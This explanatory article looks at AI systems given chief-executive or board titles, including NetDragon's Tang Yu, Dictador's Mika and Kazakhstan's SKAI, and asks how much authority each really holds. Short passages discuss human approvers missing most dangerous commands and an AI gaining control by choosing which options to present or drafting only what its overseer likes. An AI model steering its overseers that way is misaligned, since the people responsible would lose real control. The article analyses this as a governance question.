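# AI Systems in Executive Roles: Publicity Appointments and Real Experiments

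## What would it mean for an AI system to be an executive?

Since the 2010s, some companies have given AI systems the title of chief executive or board member. Tang Yu, at the Chinese games company NetDragon, and the robot Mika, at the rum brand Dictador, hold such titles. Since 2025, some researchers have had AI systems do a manager's work. In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic let a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) run a small office shop with real money.

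An AI system's title can have nothing to do with how much managing it does. A humanoid robot could hold the title of chief executive and give speeches at trade fairs while human directors make every decision. A program with no title or face would have more power over the business if each night it read the day's sales, changed the shop's prices and ordered stock for the morning, with nobody checking the orders before they reached the supplier.

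An appointment can be both a publicity move and a real experiment. A company may advertise its AI manager to attract attention and still let it spend money, so publicity does not prove that the system has no real power. Judging a case requires knowing what executives do, where their power comes from, and how software could gain any.

### Owners, boards and managers

Chief executives set a company's overall direction, according to *Top Executives* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation. They set policy, oversee budgets, approve contracts and appoint department heads. General and operations managers direct the daily work by drawing up staff schedules, assigning tasks and planning the use of materials. Different people do these jobs in a large company, but in an independent shop one owner or manager often handles hiring, training, quality control and supervision.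 An AI system that runs a shop is therefore doing a manager's job, whatever its title.

Authority in a company starts with its owners. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders elect a board of directors and can usually remove any director by majority vote. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board, whose members must be human, manages the business or directs those who do. The state explains in Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* that the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires executives, though some major transactions also need shareholders' consent. Executives then delegate narrower powers to managers.

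The Delaware Code does not specify what powers a chief executive has. A company's bylaws or a board resolution set its officers' titles and duties. A board could therefore appoint a human chief executive with almost nothing to decide, and no one could tell from the announcement alone.

### Formal and real authority

Economists call the person or body on whose behalf someone acts the "principal", and the one who acts the "agent". A company's board is the agent of the shareholders and the principal of the chief executive. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the right. They point out that shareholders have limited control over boards, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those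 executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

Suppose a manager must approve every stock order for a chain of shops, and a buyer prepares the orders. The buyer knows the suppliers and last month's sales, while the manager is busy with many other things. The manager can refuse an order but has no better one to put in its place, and some of the alternatives would lose money, so the manager sensibly signs. The manager has formal authority over the stock, but the buyer has real authority.

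Aghion and Tirole turned this situation into a small mathematical model, and some invented numbers show how it works. Let *E* be the chance that the manager learns enough to judge a given order, *e* the chance that the buyer does, and *α* the chance that the same order would suit both of them best. Say that *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.7. In 72 orders out of 100 (0.8 × 0.9) the buyer is informed, the manager is not, and the buyer's proposal goes through. The manager's right to overrule changes the outcome only when both are informed and they disagree:

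*E* × *e* × (1 − *α*) = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.054

So the manager signs every order and changes about 5% of them. If the right order earns the company $1,000 and the buyer's rival choice earns nothing, the right to overrule is worth $54 per order, before counting the manager's time.

The second half of the model is about motivation. A buyer who expects the manager to interfere makes less effort to find good orders, and one who cannot be overruled makes more. This half probably transfers poorly to software, because it assumes a subordinate who would rather avoid effort. The half about information transfers well. Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates gain real authority when the principal has too much to supervise or too little time, and an AI system that produces hundreds of proposals a day can cause both conditions by itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how to hand tasks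 to AI, treats as crucial the question of how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for automated checks instead of human approval, reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that a coding program asked them to approve.

A system can gain real authority even over a manager who reads carefully. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applied the distinction between formal and real authority to AI and argued that whoever proposes the options and frames the trade-offs may control the result, even though managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, a manager who carefully compares the three suppliers on a system's list has no say over a fourth that the system left out.

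Delegated authority goes further than influence over a signature. It is the power to make certain decisions that take effect without someone else's approval, granted by a person or body that can take it back. Revocable power still counts as authority, because every human division head holds power on the same terms, and hardly any manager would have authority if it didn't count. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, came close to the opposite view. They argued that formal authority sits only at the top because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, and that everyone below relies on a promise that the boss finds worth keeping.

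Whether a human checks a decision before or after it takes effect matters more in practice. Aghion and Tirole used the term "contingent delegation" for an arrangement in which the agent goes ahead without asking and the principal may stop the project later, at a cost. The principal therefore steps in only when the loss is large, and smaller mistakes stand. People who use AI for programming seem to drift towards this arrangement. Digital Watch reported in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* that experienced users stop approving each step but interrupt the program more often when something looks wrong.

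### How a language-model agent works

The word "agent" has another meaning in computing, where an AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work towards a goal over many steps. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot pay a supplier on its own.

Ordinary software around the model supplies the rest. It first sends the model a system prompt, the standing instructions for its work, which might tell it to manage a shop, keep it profitable and follow certain rules. It adds recent messages and a list of the available tools, such as a web search, an email account or a payment system. The model then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as an order for 24 cans of lemonade. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model reaches the goal or someone stops it.

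In *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison relayed a distinction that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic drew between workflows and agents. In a workflow, the models follow a pattern that programmers fixed in advance, while in an agent, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Willison's *Agents* (2025) relayed the writer Chip Huyen's division of tools into those that only read information, such as a sales report, and those that change something, such as by making a payment. An agent that has only reading tools can advise its owner but cannot commit the owner to anything.

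Memory is a weak point because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, and a business that trades for months produces more than fits. Anthropic's guide for developers describes three remedies. The software can summarize a long conversation, delete old tool results that the agent could fetch again, and let the agent write notes to outside storage and read them later. If a promise to a customer drops out of the text and was never saved in the notes, the agent can't take it into account.

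Much of an agent's authority comes from its scaffolding, which is the tools, notes, prompts and procedures built around a model so that it can do a job. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a choice that designers make separately from how capable the system is, so a very able agent that must consult someone before each action has little autonomy. The strength of a spending limit also depends on where it is placed in the scaffolding. The model will probably follow a limit written in the system prompt, but a limit coded into the payment tool blocks larger sums whatever text the model produces.

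### Six questions about any artificial executive

Six questions bring out how much authority an AI system has, whatever its title.

1. Which decisions take effect without human approval? This is the test of delegated authority. A recommendation does not pass it, however influential.
2. What can the AI commit: money, prices, contracts, staff? The answer should include amounts. It should also cover any helpers, since one agent can pass tasks to others. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a written mandate for each agent, with its purpose, scope, authority and duration, and a rule that authority may shrink as it passes down the chain but never grow.
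3. Who sets its goal, and who can change it? Usually more than one party does. Park distinguished the vendor that trains the model, the organisation that writes the prompts, and the users who put requests to it. The organisation can rewrite its prompts but cannot undo the vendor's training. In Park's tests on 20 either-or decisions, a version of Meta's Llama model with the vendor's training in values was much less able to change its recommendation to suit the circumstances than the version without it.
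4. Who can overrule or remove it? Someone nearly always can. The useful details are how soon that person would notice a mistake and what it would cost to reverse.
5. Who is legally answerable? A program has no money of its own with which to pay damages. Aghion and Tirole cite a legal literature in which the principal should answer for harm when it had the power to intervene and the agent could not pay, which describes most AI managers well.
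6. What record lets outsiders check? The Delaware Code obliges one officer of each company to keep a record of the meetings of directors and shareholders. An agent's software can log every tool request, but outsiders learn something from the log only if the company lets them see it.

Two invented cases illustrate these questions. In the first, an AI system drafts every decision of a furniture company, from prices to hiring, and a human director signs or refuses each draft. In the second, an AI system buys supplies for an office and may spend up to $500 at a time without asking.

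| Question | AI drafts, director signs | AI spends up to $500 unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect without approval? | Nothing | Purchases up to $500 |
| What can it commit? | Nothing by itself | Money, within the limit |
| Who sets the goal? | The model's vendor and the company | The model's vendor and the company |
| Who can overrule it? | The director, beforehand | The office manager, usually afterwards |
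| Who is answerable? | The company, and perhaps the director | The company |
| What record is there? | Drafts beside signed decisions | Payment log and receipts |

The first system has no delegated authority, but it may have a great deal of real authority, depending on how the director handles its drafts. Delaware Corporate Law expects directors to examine critically what management tells them. A director who examines the drafts this way keeps control, but one who signs fifty in a morning has probably lost it. Counting refusals is of limited help in telling whether the director has control. If the director signs 98 drafts in 100, the director may have stopped reading, or the system may be drafting only what the director is known to like. Aghion and Tirole warned of the same difficulty with human subordinates, who hold back projects they expect the boss to reject.

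The second system clearly has delegated authority, but over a small matter. How small depends on details that a short description leaves out, such as whether there is a limit on total spending as well as on each purchase. Without a limit on the total, the system could make a hundred purchases of $499 and spend $49,900. The manager who can overrule the system will often let a purchase stand once the goods have arrived, because returning them may cost more than the mistake.

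Neither description mentions a title, and the company could call either system its chief executive. If the furniture company gave its system that title while the director still read and rewrote the drafts, the system would be a figurehead, meaning that it would hold a title and represent the organisation but not make its decisions. The office buyer with the same title would also be a publicity appointment, but it would have real, if minor, power to spend the company's money. An outsider could tell the two apart only by seeing the payment limits and the record of which drafts the director had changed.

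## What did the AI chief executives of NetDragon and Dictador do?

NetDragon and Dictador each appointed an AI chief executive in the late summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. NetDragon makes online games and classroom technology, and its appointee, Tang Yu, is an animated character that fronts the company's office software. Dictador sells luxury Colombian rum, and its appointee, Mika, is a robot built to look like a woman. Skubis and Wodarski (2024) compared the two and concluded that both need human oversight. It is hard to establish how much the companies let either AI decide, because most of the information comes from the companies' own publicity.

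### Tang Yu's title

On 25 August 2022 NetDragon announced the appointment of Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft, with immediate effect. In an April 2026 history of the case, the reference website Meta-Guide pointed out that the title did not extend to the parent company, NetDragon Websoft Holdings, whose shares trade in Hong Kong. The parent has had a human chief executive, Liu Luyuan, since 2007, according to NetDragon's *Management Team* page, and the company's *Annual Report 2022* also lists him in that post.

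News reports often missed the distinction. In the China Daily article *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise*, Cheng (2022) described Tang Yu as the head of the listed parent. Editorji's *Gaming company appoints AI bot as CEO* (March 2023) described a chatbot whose duties included making executive decisions. The financial database Zonebourse lists a "Yu Tang" who "currently works" at the Fujian company, in the same format as its entries for people.

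A rotating chief executive normally takes turns in the post with colleagues, but NetDragon does not seem to have named anyone who takes turns with Tang Yu. Meta-Guide found no report of a change in the title by April 2026. A human holds a very similar title at the same subsidiary. NetDragon's management page, in a version from late 2024 or after, lists Zheng Yicheng as the subsidiary's "chief executive director" and representative, which may mean the legal representative that Chinese law requires a company to have. The page lists managers from the chairman down to the financial controller, but not Tang Yu.

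NetDragon's annual report for 2022 also does not mention Tang Yu in the chairman's statement, the business review or the pages on staff relations, though these sections discuss AI for classrooms and new ways of rewarding employees. Shareholders would have wanted to know if the company had really put a machine in charge of its main subsidiary.

NetDragon announced mostly administrative duties for Tang Yu. Cheng said the company expected Tang Yu to streamline paperwork, speed up tasks and improve their quality. The system would also serve as a live data hub, help with everyday decisions and make risk management more effective. Cheng said it was responsible for organisational management and public relations for NetDragon's metaverse business, its ventures in shared virtual worlds.

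### The paperwork behind the character

Tang Yu's software was already several years old when NetDragon gave it the chief executive title in 2022. Meta-Guide dates Tang Yu's official employment to 6 September 2017, but NetDragon said in an April 2024 notice that Tang Yu joined as a vice president in 2018. The company's vice chairman, Leung Lim Kin, told the Chinese news site Huanqiu that NetDragon brought in AI employees in 2017, so the software may have come before the vice president title. Before the 2022 promotion, the character also fronted an online recruitment event with Tsinghua University in 2020, and NetDragon showed a physical robot version at a technology summit in Fuzhou in 2021.

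According to company figures that Meta-Guide collected, the AI team under Tang Yu had processed more than 300,000 document approvals and sent nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings by August 2022. It had also issued 1,288 rewards and punishments to staff and was running training sessions with a total attendance of more than 40,000 a year.

These are believable numbers for an office system. The group had 5,135 employees at the end of 2022, according to its annual report. If the approvals built up evenly over the five years from 2017, they come to 60,000 a year:

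60,000 ÷ 5,135 ≈ 12 approvals per employee per year

One form a month is about what an employee might submit for leave, expenses and purchases. The training figure is about eight sessions per employee per year, which is also reasonable if some were short online lessons. NetDragon could have invented these totals, but a publicist making up figures for an AI chief executive would probably have chosen something more impressive than reminders.

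The later figures seem less reliable. In April 2024, when an industry forum in Guangzhou named Tang Yu China's best virtual employee of the year, NetDragon again reported "over 300,000" approvals and "nearly 500,000" reminders, although at the earlier pace the approvals should have been near 400,000 by then. The notice also credited Tang Yu's team with mentoring more than 40,000 colleagues a year, about eight times the group's workforce at the end of 2022, apparently because someone had counted attendances as people. The senior director who accepted the award runs NetDragon's "IP operations", which suggests that the company manages Tang Yu at least partly as a character it owns.

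The most informative account comes from Yu Le, the head of NetDragon's digital human programme, whom Cheng interviewed in December 2022. Yu described a system that took over simple work such as filling in forms. When the data showed that an employee was working long hours or performing poorly, the system started a conversation with the employee and sent a report to their superiors. The company told Cheng that the AI team handled 90% of its leave request reviews. But Yu also said Tang Yu would need to accumulate data for a long time before it could learn and make decisions independently.

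Software can handle 90% of leave requests without making independent decisions. Suppose an employee with six days of leave remaining asks for three. A program can compare the two numbers, check that enough colleagues will be at work, and approve the request by a rule written by someone in the personnel department. This is a workflow as Schluntz and Zhang define it, because people fixed the steps in advance. NetDragon did not explain what it meant by "managed", so its program may have given the final approval or only prepared the request for a manager.

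The 1,288 rewards and punishments matter more than the leave forms. They average about 260 a year, or roughly one for every 20 employees. A fixed rule could produce these too, such as one that records a demerit whenever someone misses a deadline. If a manager had to confirm each one, the manager would keep the formal authority, but the software would still determine which employees came to the manager's attention. The reports on poor performance would give the software the same kind of influence. Tang Yu's software may therefore have had more effect on the working lives of junior staff than on any decision that a chief executive makes.

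NetDragon's case for the appointment has some merit. Its chairman, Liu Dejian, said the company wanted to use AI to transform its operations and make its management open and highly transparent. According to Yu, many employees were more willing to bring demands and suggestions to the digital chief executive than to a human one. That may well be true of people who would rather not complain to their boss in person, though NetDragon published no survey to support it. A single name and face could also help staff navigate separate programs for approvals, training and reminders. The company also kept automating. Leung told Huanqiu that NetDragon had begun a general move of its internal affairs to AI the year before, and Meta-Guide reports that measures tied to the company's AI strategy saved about 100 million yuan in staff costs in 2024. No published figure isolates the effect of Tang Yu's software.

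### Did the share price show that Tang Yu worked?

Much of the coverage added that NetDragon's shares had risen under its AI chief executive. Arroyave Guevara, in *Video game company NetDragon Websoft appoints AI as CEO*, put the rise under the headline and cited Business Insider. Editorji gave the company's market value as about $1.1 billion. The claim then appeared in the academic literature, where Skubis and Wodarski credited Tang Yu with "significantly improving the company's stock market value".

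According to Meta-Guide's figures, NetDragon's shares traded at 14 to 16 Hong Kong dollars around the announcement and at about 16 in March 2023, a small gain of between 0 and 14%. The Hang Seng index of large Hong Kong companies was around 20,000 points at both times, so NetDragon may have modestly beaten the market. Its shares later reached about 23 dollars during the general enthusiasm for AI that followed ChatGPT.

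Even a large rise in the share price would not have been evidence about the AI's decisions, because the software had been processing forms since 2017 or 2018 and only its title changed in August 2022. Any reaction among investors that week was to the announcement. Measuring that reaction would require comparing the shares with the market and with similar companies over the day or two after the news, before other events could affect the price.

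Other events may also have affected NetDragon's share price. In the same month as the appointment, the company declared a special dividend of half a Hong Kong dollar per share, worth more than 3% of the share price. The group's revenue for the first half of the year had risen 26%, and Hong Kong companies must publish their half-year results by the end of August. The share price also reflects the whole group, and Tang Yu's subsidiary is only one company in it. Education brought in 55% of the group's revenue in 2022, and its best-known education business, Promethean, which makes classroom screens, is a separate subsidiary.

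It would be as wrong to blame Tang Yu for the later fall in NetDragon's shares as to credit it with the earlier rise. At the end of March 2023, NetDragon published its results for 2022, which included Tang Yu's first four months in the post. Doug Young, writing for the financial site Bamboo Works, reported that the shares fell when the market opened because revenue had shrunk and profit had dropped sharply in the second half of the year. By April 2026, with Tang Yu still in the post, the shares were at 8 to 10 dollars, 29% to 50% below their level at the appointment.

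### Mika and the rum club

Dictador (2022) announced on 27 September 2022 that it had hired the first robot chief executive of a global company, named Mika. It said the contract was dated 30 August, five days after NetDragon's announcement, and that Mika's first day was 1 September. Dictador described the contract as one with the robot. A robot cannot be a party to a contract, so if there was an agreement, it was presumably with the manufacturer, Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. Hanson Robotics had earlier built Sophia, a talking humanoid famous for its interviews, and Dictador presented Mika as Sophia's more advanced sister.

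The announcement gave the robot few duties for a chief executive. Mika would be the "official face" of Dictador and a board member, responsible for a project called the Arthouse Spirits DAO and for communicating with its community. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that pools money and votes on its use through software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Dictador did not specify which of its companies had given the robot a board seat, or whether the seat came with a vote. (The next section covers AI board members elsewhere and the law on directors.)

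This DAO was a members' club for rich rum collectors. According to CoinMarketCap, a site that tracks cryptocurrencies, a collector was supposed to start by buying a membership NFT, a unique digital token whose ownership is recorded on the blockchain. The collector would then deposit it and receive other tokens that carried a vote on the club's affairs and a share of its returns. Members could then buy one of 1,000 treasury NFTs and, after two years, exchange it for a bottle from a store of rare spirits in the Netherlands. The club would release no more than 5% of the bottles in a year, so emptying the store would take at least 20 years.

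The March press release launching the scheme said the club would spend the proceeds on rum from Dictador (ArtHouse Spirits DAO, 2023), so Dictador, as the supplier, stood to gain from every sale. Epilog Creative Studio, which designed the tokens, gave a minimum price of $10,000 a bottle in *Dictador Arthouse Spirits DAO*. At that price, the 1,000 treasury tokens would have brought in at least $10 million. Late in 2023, Tegan Jones of the business site SmartCompany concluded that the robot's real job was to front a community "pushing 'luxury rum' NFTs".

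Claims about the club's wealth varied widely. In September 2022 Dictador valued the treasury at more than $50 million. Six months later the club put it at a little over $1.5 million. The studio Epilog gave $1.5 billion, about a thousand times the club's figure. This may have been a typo, or the studio may have been thinking of Dictador's whole stock of aged rum. These discrepancies are serious for a scheme that invited people to invest, and they are a reason to be careful with Dictador's claims about its robot.

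These descriptions don't give Mika any power over the club. Token holders would vote, and a human team would buy the rum. The robot's announced role was to talk to members, and Dictador advertised the chance to "meet and hang out with Mika" as a benefit of joining.

### A second debut in 2023

Mika became widely known a year later, after ChatGPT had made AI a common subject in newspapers. Some outlets presented the appointment as new. Fortune (2023) reported that Dictador "has appointed a robot" and quoted a statement from the previous September's press release that called the board's decision revolutionary and bold.

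Reuters reported in *Meet AI robot Mika, 'experimental CEO' of drinks company* (2023), carried by the Philippine broadcaster ABS-CBN, that Mika had started by identifying potential clients for collectible rums and had since moved on to tasks such as choosing artists to design bottles. The robot ran on language models similar to those behind ChatGPT. When Reuters asked whether Mika could dismiss a colleague, Marek Szoldrowski, the president of Dictador Europe, said nobody need worry about AI hiring or firing anyone, because human executives still made the significant decisions. The report stated that the robot had no actual executive powers.

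Szoldrowski nevertheless told the business site MaltaCEOs that Mika was "definitely, in fact, CEO". In *Mika*, an undated page on its website, Dictador called the robot a "fully operational executive" and "not just a symbolic figurehead", and credited it with key decisions in marketing, branding, online sales and customer engagement. This seems to conflict with Szoldrowski's answer to Reuters, unless Dictador considers none of those decisions significant.

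The page also offers very little that an outsider could check. It gives no budget, date or sales figure for any of the robot's supposed initiatives. Its most specific claim is that Mika "helped facilitate" partnerships with artists such as Richard Orlinski, which could mean only that it arranged meetings. Choosing the artist would be a real decision if the company were bound by the choice, but producing a list of names for a human to pick from would mean little.

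Fox Business filmed Mika around the beginning of November 2023. In a company video, the robot spoke of making decisions swiftly and accurately, but the reporter Lauren Simonetti noticed a "significant delay" before it answered questions, according to Fox Business' *'Mika' becomes world's first AI human-like robot CEO*. The delay could come from the time software needs to recognise speech, compose an answer and turn it into sound, and it is little evidence of how much authority the robot had. But it does suggest that Mika was a poor fit even for the role of company spokesperson, the part of the job Dictador had announced most clearly.

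The same article described Mika as a research project between Hanson Robotics and Dictador, which had customised the robot to represent the company and its values. David Hanson, the head of Hanson Robotics, argued that for AI to be safe, people need to teach it to care about humans, and that making machines more humanlike helps. His argument applies to humanoid robots in general and doesn't explain why one should be a chief executive.

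Dictador's better argument was that it could learn from the appointment. In *Is this Polish drinks company's AI-powered CEO a gimmick or the future*, a Euronews article by Ní Chúláin (2023), Szoldrowski said the company was asking what firms like it would become and thought it worth involving AI to find out. He expected human and AI chief executives to work side by side and use their different strengths. A small company can reasonably try something odd to see what happens, and "experimental CEO" was a fair label if that was the aim. But an experiment needs a result that could turn out to be unfavourable. Dictador could have compared the clients that Mika found with those that its sales staff found, for example, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

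### Where both are now

Neither company seems to have withdrawn its appointment. *China's NetDragon bets on AI to reshape global education with '3E' model* (Cheng, 2025) still called Tang Yu NetDragon's rotating chief executive in August 2025. NetDragon had shown the character as a hologram at an exhibition, where a large language model allowed it to hold live conversations. This was a real advance on the form-filling software of 2022, but the ability to converse did not by itself give Tang Yu any more power over the company.

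NetDragon's main investment in AI has meanwhile gone into a platform of AI agents rather than its AI chief executive. In the *Annual Report* for 2024, the chairman said the platform helps to produce the company's games, from artwork and programming to testing and customer service. In its review of 2025, NetDragon (2026) highlighted a visit from Ghana's president, a United Nations invitation and television coverage.

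As of August 2026, Dictador's brand site still listed the first humanoid robot chief executive among its achievements. The site also attributes to Reuters a line about Mika leading the company's growth and strategy planning, although Reuters reported that the robot had no executive powers. The page does not mention the Arthouse Spirits DAO. Neither Dictador nor the club appears to have announced that the club had closed, or how many tokens it sold. Dictador also announced a plan to issue rum-backed crypto tokens with the group that owns the Warsaw Stock Exchange, according to The Daily Pour's *World's First*. Humans still manage the drinks business, and sales at Dictador Europe fell 5.6% in 2024, according to the company profile in EMIS's *Dictador Europe" Sp. z o.o. (Poland)*.

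### Putting the six questions to Tang Yu and Mika

| Question | Tang Yu | Mika |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect without approval? | Possibly leave requests and other routine forms | Nothing known, unless its choice of artists was final |
| What can it commit? | Perhaps staff leave, rewards and demerits; no known budget | No known budget |
| Who sets the goal? | NetDragon, which built the system | Hanson Robotics and Dictador |
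| Who can overrule or remove it? | Presumably NetDragon's human managers; no published procedure | Dictador's human executives |
| Who is answerable? | Presumably the subsidiary and its human officers | Presumably Dictador and its human officers |
| What record is there? | Company totals from 2022, partly repeated in 2024 | Press releases, interviews and a web page |

On this evidence, Mika is a figurehead. The president of Dictador Europe assigned the significant decisions to humans and left the robot tasks that would suit a marketing assistant. The one possible exception is the choice of artists, which would give Mika delegated authority over a small part of the company's design work.

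Tang Yu is more complicated because the name refers to both a character and a working system. The character is a figurehead too, since it holds a chief executive's title while humans run the subsidiary and its parent. The system probably saved managers a lot of clerical work, and it may have made the final decision on thousands of leave requests. If so, it passes the test of delegated authority in a narrow sense. Most people would hesitate to call this management, because whoever wrote the leave rules had already determined the outcome of each request. Many companies use ordinary personnel software to do the same job.

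There is also no public record of either system making a costly mistake. NetDragon's software processed 300,000 forms, so it probably made errors that the company did not disclose. Mika's clean record is easier to explain because the robot does not commit any money.

The companies could settle most of the remaining doubt with documents they probably already have. NetDragon's approval log would show how many requests the software refused on its own and how often a manager reversed it. For Mika, one contract with an artist whom the robot picked and Dictador's staff opposed would be enough.

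## Has an AI system held a seat or a vote on a company board?

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a seat on its board in September 2025 and announced that SKAI would vote. Organisations in Hong Kong, the Nordic countries and Abu Dhabi had already made similar appointments. An AI's power should be easier to judge on a board than in the positions given to Tang Yu and Mika, because boards decide by majority and a director has hardly any power alone. The best evidence would be a recorded vote by the AI that changed a result, but none of these organisations seems to have published one.

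The announcements often fail to distinguish between four roles. A director votes on the board's decisions and owes the company legal duties, such as taking proper care and putting its interests first. An observer attends meetings and may speak but has no vote. An adviser gives an opinion when the board asks for one. A tool is software that directors or their staff use when they choose. Kole (2024), in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, called the Abu Dhabi system the first AI board member in the Middle East, although the company had appointed it as an observer.

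### VITAL and Alicia T.

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund that invested in treatments for age-related disease, announced on 13 May 2014 that it had appointed a piece of software called VITAL to its board (*Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member*, 2014). VITAL, short for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences, looked for financing trends in databases of life science companies and used those trends to predict which investments would succeed. Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014) described it as an equal member of the board. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that it was the sixth member and would vote on whether the fund invested in a company.

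Charles Groome of Deep Knowledge Ventures told Business Insider that the goal was "to draw attention developing it as an independent decision maker". The grammar is unclear, but he seems to have meant that the fund wanted people to notice its plans for the software. If the fund was still developing VITAL into an independent decision maker in May 2014, the program was probably giving advice at that point. The human members could presumably read its forecast before they voted, and if it persuaded most of them, VITAL's own vote would not have changed the result. There seems to be no public record of its vote changing an investment decision, and it is unclear how long the arrangement lasted.

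In October 2016 the Nordic IT company Tieto appointed an AI system called Alicia T. to the leadership team of its data-driven businesses unit. The unit was three months old, and its managers ranked well below the company's board. Tieto described Alicia T. as the first AI on a leadership team at any company listed on the Nordic OMX exchanges, according to Electronic Specifier's *AI appointed to the leadership of data-driven businesses unit*. FinTech Futures' *Alicia key to Tieto's AI leadership team* reported that Alicia T. could vote and that colleagues could ask it questions in conversation.

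Tieto openly described Alicia T. as a basic construction that would develop further, and Taneli Tikka, the unit's head of innovation, wanted to "see where this project leads us", as Finextra's *Tieto appoints bot to leadership team* reported. The unit sold help with data-driven services, so an AI colleague was also a good advertisement for it. It is unclear whether Alicia T. ever cast a vote or what became of it.

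### An observer in Abu Dhabi

International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate then worth $238 billion, made a more modest claim for its system, Aiden Insight. Fortune (2024) reported that IHC gave the system an observer seat on its board in February 2024, with backing from Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42. In the announcement by IHC (2024), the chairman, Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, promised "unparalleled data analysis and strategic insights". After the system's first board meeting, on 6 May 2024, IHC described it as a non-voting observer.

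IHC has published some of the advice that its board received. In November 2024 IHC reported that Aiden Insight had recommended giving priority to receivables, the money that customers owe the company. It had also recommended better corporate governance and a faster introduction of AI across departments to reduce costs. Revenue for the first nine months of the year had risen 49.4% and profit after tax 18.3%. A company whose sales grow by half will usually have many more unpaid invoices, so the advice about receivables was sensible, though a competent finance director would probably have given it too. Profit had also shrunk as a share of revenue, by about a fifth:

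1.183 ÷ 1.494 ≈ 0.79

The recommendation to reduce costs may have been a response to this.

IHC replaced the system in 2025 with Aiden Insight 2.0, which runs on the company's own computers. According to Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* (2025), IHC developed the new version with Aleria, a firm that makes AI for executives, and IHC's chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, called the system a strategic cornerstone. IHC (2025) reported that the new version advised the board to stay disciplined in allocating capital, keep growing in priority sectors and watch its exposure to technology and energy markets. Advice this general is hard to test, because almost anything the board did next would be consistent with it.

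*Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC* (Reddy, 2024) relays the company's explanation that the system, unlike a public chatbot, draws on IHC's internal data. Access to that data could well make it better at analysis, but supporting the headline would require at least one decision that the board made differently after hearing from the system.

### SKAI's seat in Kazakhstan

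On 26 September 2025, an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, which holds the Kazakh state's stakes in large companies, including the national railway. A human member had left the board the day before. The government is Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder, and the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs the board. In *First in the Region* (2025), Samruk-Kazyna called SKAI a "digital independent member" with voting rights and "a new tool" for better governance. Fergana News asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt.

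The system runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and the fund has given it the board's decisions dating back to 2008. Its first meeting was on 17 October 2025. According to *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), SKAI reported that purchases from Kazakh producers had risen 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that the fund would comfortably exceed its purchasing plan. The account does not mention a vote. It ends with an instruction to the fund's managers to do more for domestic producers, but Bektenov had pressed for the same thing earlier in the meeting, so SKAI's report probably did not prompt the instruction.

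The government's account lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for the first nine months of 2025, against 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. One of the earlier figures looks wrong, because there can't be fewer contracts than producers unless several producers share a contract. The mistake may be SKAI's or the press office's, but a careful director would question it.

The fund's annual report gives SKAI's attendance but not its votes. In *Board of Directors and its Committees*, Samruk-Kazyna recorded that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election, and explained every absence, including SKAI's, only by "objective reasons". The board decides by simple majority after its committees examine proposals, and SKAI does not sit on the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee. Most of the board's 21 meetings that year were "absentee" meetings,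 in which members vote without gathering, so the fund may well have a written record of how SKAI voted.

Samruk-Kazyna's later descriptions of SKAI are more modest than its announcement. The fund's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members but counts four independent directors, all of them human. *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes SKAI as a platform that the board has used since September 2025. However, the fund has not withdrawn the appointment and still listed SKAI as a director in August 2026.

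### When one more vote matters

SKAI joined six human directors on a board of seven, where a proposal needed four votes to pass. Its vote could change the result only if the humans split 3–3.

How often this would happen depends on how much the directors disagree. Suppose that each of the six supports a given proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others. There are 20 ways to choose which three of them are in favour, so the chance of an even split is:

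20 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)³

If every director voted by coin toss, *p* would be 0.5 and SKAI would decide about 31% of the votes. But managers usually bring proposals they expect the board to approve. If *p* is 0.95, SKAI would decide about 0.2% of the votes. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 matters in 2025, and at that rate SKAI would cast a deciding vote about once every six years. This is only a rough guide, because directors influence one another.

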